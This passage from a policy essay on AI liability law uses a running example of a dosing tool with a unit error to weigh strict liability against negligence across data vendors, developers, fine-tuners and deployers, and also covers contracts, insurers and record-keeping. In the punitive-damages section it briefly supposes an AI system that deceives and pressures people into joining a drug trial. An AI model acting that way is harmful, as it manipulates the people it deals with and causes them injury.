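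The models assume courts can identify the right precaution. If the vendor expects a jury to blame the fine-tuner and the developer too, it again expects to pay only a share. The models also assume victims can prove their cases. If a vendor would bear the whole loss but there is only a 1 in 20 chance that anyone will trace the error to it, it also expects to pay $30,000. Better records and data attribution would therefore strengthen the vendor's incentive to take precautions even if the law stayed the same.

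Finally, the models assume that the vendor can pay. If its assets are worth only $150,000, a 20 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $30,000, and it skips the check under either rule.

### Five allocations compared

The table lists predictions of how companies would respond if the law placed the loss on one type of party, or on all of them jointly. The predictions are based on what each party controls, not on measurements.

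| Who bears the loss | Data screening | Documentation | Testing | Monitoring | Open release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Strongest for errors in its own records | Better records of sources and labels | Little change, since it has no model | Little change | Developers have less reason to hold back |
| Developer | Samples data and demands promises from vendors | Keeps records that help it recover from vendors | More testing before release | More on its own servers | Less, since it can't correct copies |
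| Fine-tuner | Checks its own data | Asks developers for more information | Strongest for the tool's actual use | Follows up customers' reports | Developers have less reason to hold back |
| Deployer | Almost none | Keeps logs of answers and corrections | Fifty repeated tests, or none | Strongest, since it sees the patients | Developers have less reason to hold back |
| All jointly | Depends on the shares and on who can pay | Each keeps records that blame the others | Duplicated, or left to someone else | The richest party watches the rest | Riskier for a rich developer |

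The fine-tuner knows how clinics will use the tool, which is a reason to place the whole loss on it. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that a downstream company may be unable to reverse a choice made upstream, and may have to change suppliers to get the behavior it wants. An update to the base model can also break a tool that worked the day before. The fine-tuner can test for such problems, but if only two or three base models are good enough for its purpose, it may have little power to get them fixed.

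One clear advantage of joint liability is that a rich developer that might have to pay an insolvent vendor's share has a reason to inspect that vendor's data and avoid careless suppliers. When every party is solvent, however, contribution returns each party to its own share, and a small share again gives only a weak incentive to take care.

Negligence comes closest to giving each party its own task. The vendor checks units, the fine-tuner tests doses, and a clinic that hears of a tenfold error stops using the tool. But if everyone was careful and someone was hurt anyway, no one is liable under negligence. Weil, who helped design Rhode Island's S 358, would have the developer pay if neither the user nor the fine-tuner intended the system's wrongful conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

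### When contracts undo the allocation

In a 1960 article, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost, they will reach the efficient result no matter where the law first places a loss. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for the child's injury. The developer's own check would cost $150,000, and the vendor's would cost $40,000. If the developer pays the vendor $60,000 to do the check, the developer saves $90,000, the vendor earns $20,000, and the vendor does the cheapest check.

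Bargaining works for two companies that know about the problem and can confirm that the vendor did the work. It works much less well for fifty clinics, because each would benefit from a check that the others paid for. The child can't bargain at all. Weil notes that customers can put pressure on a company by leaving if its product hurts them, but third parties can't.

Contracts often shift the loss away from the party best able to prevent it. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, not bodily injury. Even large customers often accept these terms because there are few leading providers.

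Under such a cap, the prospect of being sued by a clinic gives the supplier of the dosing tool little reason to test it. The supplier still has a reason to test because the child can also sue, and the cap doesn't bind the child. Letting victims sue companies they never dealt with therefore preserves the incentive to make products safe, as well as victims' access to compensation.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would void contracts requiring others to indemnify a frontier developer. The bill would stop a powerful developer from passing its losses to weaker customers, but it might also void a sensible agreement in which a fine-tuner accepted responsibility for what its own training did to the model.

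### Strict liability or negligence

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much of the remaining harm a careful developer should pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil notes that developers keep the profits of a risky system while strangers bear part of the danger. A tax could correct a similar problem with carbon dioxide, because a ton does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from. A model's risk is harder to calculate in advance, so Weil would make the developer pay when harm occurs.

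Strict liability also rewards precautions that nobody has tried yet. Under negligence, a developer that follows established practice is usually not liable. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for every wrong dose, so it would have a reason to invent a better way to detect unit errors.

Ramakrishnan objects that developers keep only part of the benefits of their models. Suppose a release would produce $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would earn $30 million, and $50 million in expected harm even with reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $20 million and would cancel the release, although society would have gained $50 million. Under negligence, it would go ahead.

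Now suppose the total benefits are only $40 million. Society would lose $10 million from the release. Strict liability would prevent the release, but negligence would do so only if a court were willing to call the release itself careless. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the benefits to others are and how well courts can judge a decision to release.

Weil's answer is to subsidize the benefits directly and still charge developers for the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks that legislators are unlikely to enact subsidies precise enough to do this and that officials would find them very hard to run. His objection is strongest for free models and datasets. It is weaker for a vendor that sells dosing records, because buyers will pay most of what the records are worth to them.

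Economists make a related argument about activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity someone does. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the store because it is prettier. The driver may drive perfectly and still expose more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. If the driver had to pay for every accident, he would have a financial reason to avoid the extra miles.

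In the dosing case, the fine-tuner might earn $30,000 from offering children's doses, while the expected harm from them remains $50,000 even after every reasonable check. Strict liability would lead it to drop the feature. Negligence would have that effect only if a jury could find that offering the feature was itself careless.

Ramakrishnan believes juries often could. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended dangerously misaligned behavior by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine* when it pointed to GPT-4o's safety tests. That is good evidence of what defense lawyers expect juries to accept, but weaker evidence about less visible choices, such as how many medical uses to allow.

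Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's AI project, argues in an abstract reproduced on LexBlog that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Customers pay for this duplication through higher prices, so strict liability could leave people worse off even if it reduced accidents. The duplication is smaller where health insurers can recover their payments from the victim's damages award.

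### Harms larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns, which weakens liability for very large harms. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The risk of that damage is 2 percent without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes.

| Regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected total cost to the developer | Expected total cost to society |
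|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer's total is the cost of the regime plus the expected loss of its $5 billion. Society's total uses the full $200 billion instead. A strictly liable developer would choose the basic regime, though the comprehensive one is by far the best for everyone else.

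Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better, because the developer can escape liability by taking more care. On his figures, this is only partly true. If a court required the advanced regime, the developer would comply, since paying $50 million is better than an expected loss of $60 million. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, because its extra $150 million reduces the expected harm by $800 million. A purely self-interested developer would not spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million, so it would choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

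He accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence. His more practical point is that, under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell executives that better testing may protect the firm in court. Under strict liability, they largely lose that argument. He also warns that a developer already facing ruinous damages might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay them.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives and pressures 100 people into joining a drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion.

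That sum gives the right incentive only if the smaller accident is certain to happen. If it happened in one deployment out of ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would also be 200 times the victims' compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts resist such multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. He concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might learn to eliminate the smaller accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated.

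### What insurers have done

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. An insurer exposed to the full $200 billion would charge far less for a model with comprehensive safeguards, which would give the developer a reason to adopt them. But such an insurer would be hard to find. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, or 0.15 percent of the loss in Ramakrishnan's example. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

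Insurers have mostly responded to the growth in AI lawsuits by preparing to withdraw coverage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could end coverage. Some insurers have only secured the option to exclude AI claims. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

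Many existing insurance policies don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

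An insurance exclusion gives a rich fine-tuner more reason to test, because the company must pay for injuries itself. A small data vendor without coverage may instead go bankrupt, leaving the injured child without compensation.

A few specialist insurers are trying to reward safety. Munich Re agrees with a customer on a target error rate and pays if the system does worse. Beazley asks structured questions about how a company manages AI before offering coverage. The specialist policies CSIS describes pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That could cover the child's injury many times over, but not the harm from a fault that reached thousands of clinics through the same base model.

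The record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers are better at demanding simple precautions than at judging complicated ones. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, standard in industry. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, found that insurers relied on long questionnaires, set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, and gave customers little reward for better security.

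Both accounts can be right. An insurer can easily confirm that a company uses multi-factor authentication, and it could check a vendor's unit labels by comparing a sample with the hospital's files. Confirming that a dataset won't cause emergent misalignment would be much harder, because even developers lack a reliable test for that.

### Testing, disclosure and records

Liability can discourage testing because a company's own tests can show what it knew. Ramakrishnan adds that test results can also help prove causation and expose the company to punitive damages.

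Liability can also discourage developers from keeping records. Suppose the family would win 80 percent of the time if the developer kept its data sources and copies of the model, but only 30 percent of the time if it didn't. If the expected harm is $600,000, keeping these records adds $300,000 to the developer's expected liability. Deleting them after an injury could bring sanctions, but never creating them is usually safer for the developer.

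Strict liability would not solve this, since evidence of causation would still hurt the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks it could make matters worse. A developer that offers a model through its own servers may have logs showing that an attacker used the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Under either rule, the developer gains by choosing the riskier form of release, but under negligence a jury might find that choice careless.

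*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, that documentation reduces liability for responsible developers, based on examples from nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity. This is plausible under negligence, where a vendor can use its record of checks as a defense. Under strict liability, the same record would not spare the vendor from paying compensation. The effect of documentation also depends heavily on who controls the records. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers provided by cyber insurers after an attack sometimes kept information about a company's safeguards out of the files because they feared plaintiffs would use it, so insurers couldn't learn which safeguards worked.

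### What lawsuits have changed

Several companies changed their products after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents filed their suit. In October it reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's responses to distressed users, partly by writing and rating answers. That month, about a year after Megan Garcia sued it, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats.

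The timing suggests that lawsuits mattered, but it isn't enough to separate their effects from those of news coverage and regulators' inquiries. OpenAI's work with experts is the most relevant to training data because it shows that a developer can pay for better-informed ratings when it has a strong enough reason.

Lawsuits can also reveal information. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it pays, and a study in which private lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls. He sees the information revealed as an advantage of negligence, because a plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to investigate how the company made its decisions.

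Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice liability in 2020 and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. One likely reason is that insurance pays most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on their own record. A data vendor whose premium depended only on its revenue would similarly have a weak incentive to prevent harm.

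The jaw implant litigation provides the closest evidence on upstream suppliers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied patents after suppliers of implant materials faced a surge in liability risk. Innovation in medical implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' patenting of the materials did not change significantly. DuPont, one of the suppliers, had plenty of other customers and could stop selling to implant makers. A large data company could likewise stop selling medical records to AI developers, which would harm the companies building medical tools and their patients. The study did not measure injuries, so it can't show whether the lost implants would have been safe.

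### Regulation alongside liability

Regulation can require a test before anyone gets hurt, and it can apply to companies that couldn't pay for the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulation also works well with liability. Courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, which gives companies another reason to comply. Liability can also cover dangers the regulator missed, and industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

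Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write good rules for technology that its makers don't fully understand. He argues that a company will keep looking for improvements if it must pay for harm, but can stop once it complies if it only has to follow a rule. Kevin Frazier, in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), worries about "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. That is a real danger for training data, since a vendor could document thousands of labels without opening any of the hospital's files.

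In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed rules might be premature, but he now considers them urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He wants a law that requires frontier developers to investigate their risks and gives independent experts the power to check that they do.

He also suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm. A similar penalty could apply to missing records, but it would have to be large. In the example where records raise the family's chance of winning from 30 to 80 percent, a court would have to multiply the damages by about 2.7 just to make the developer indifferent to whether it kept records. A rule that required records from the start, enforced by inspections, would not depend on a family winning a case without them.
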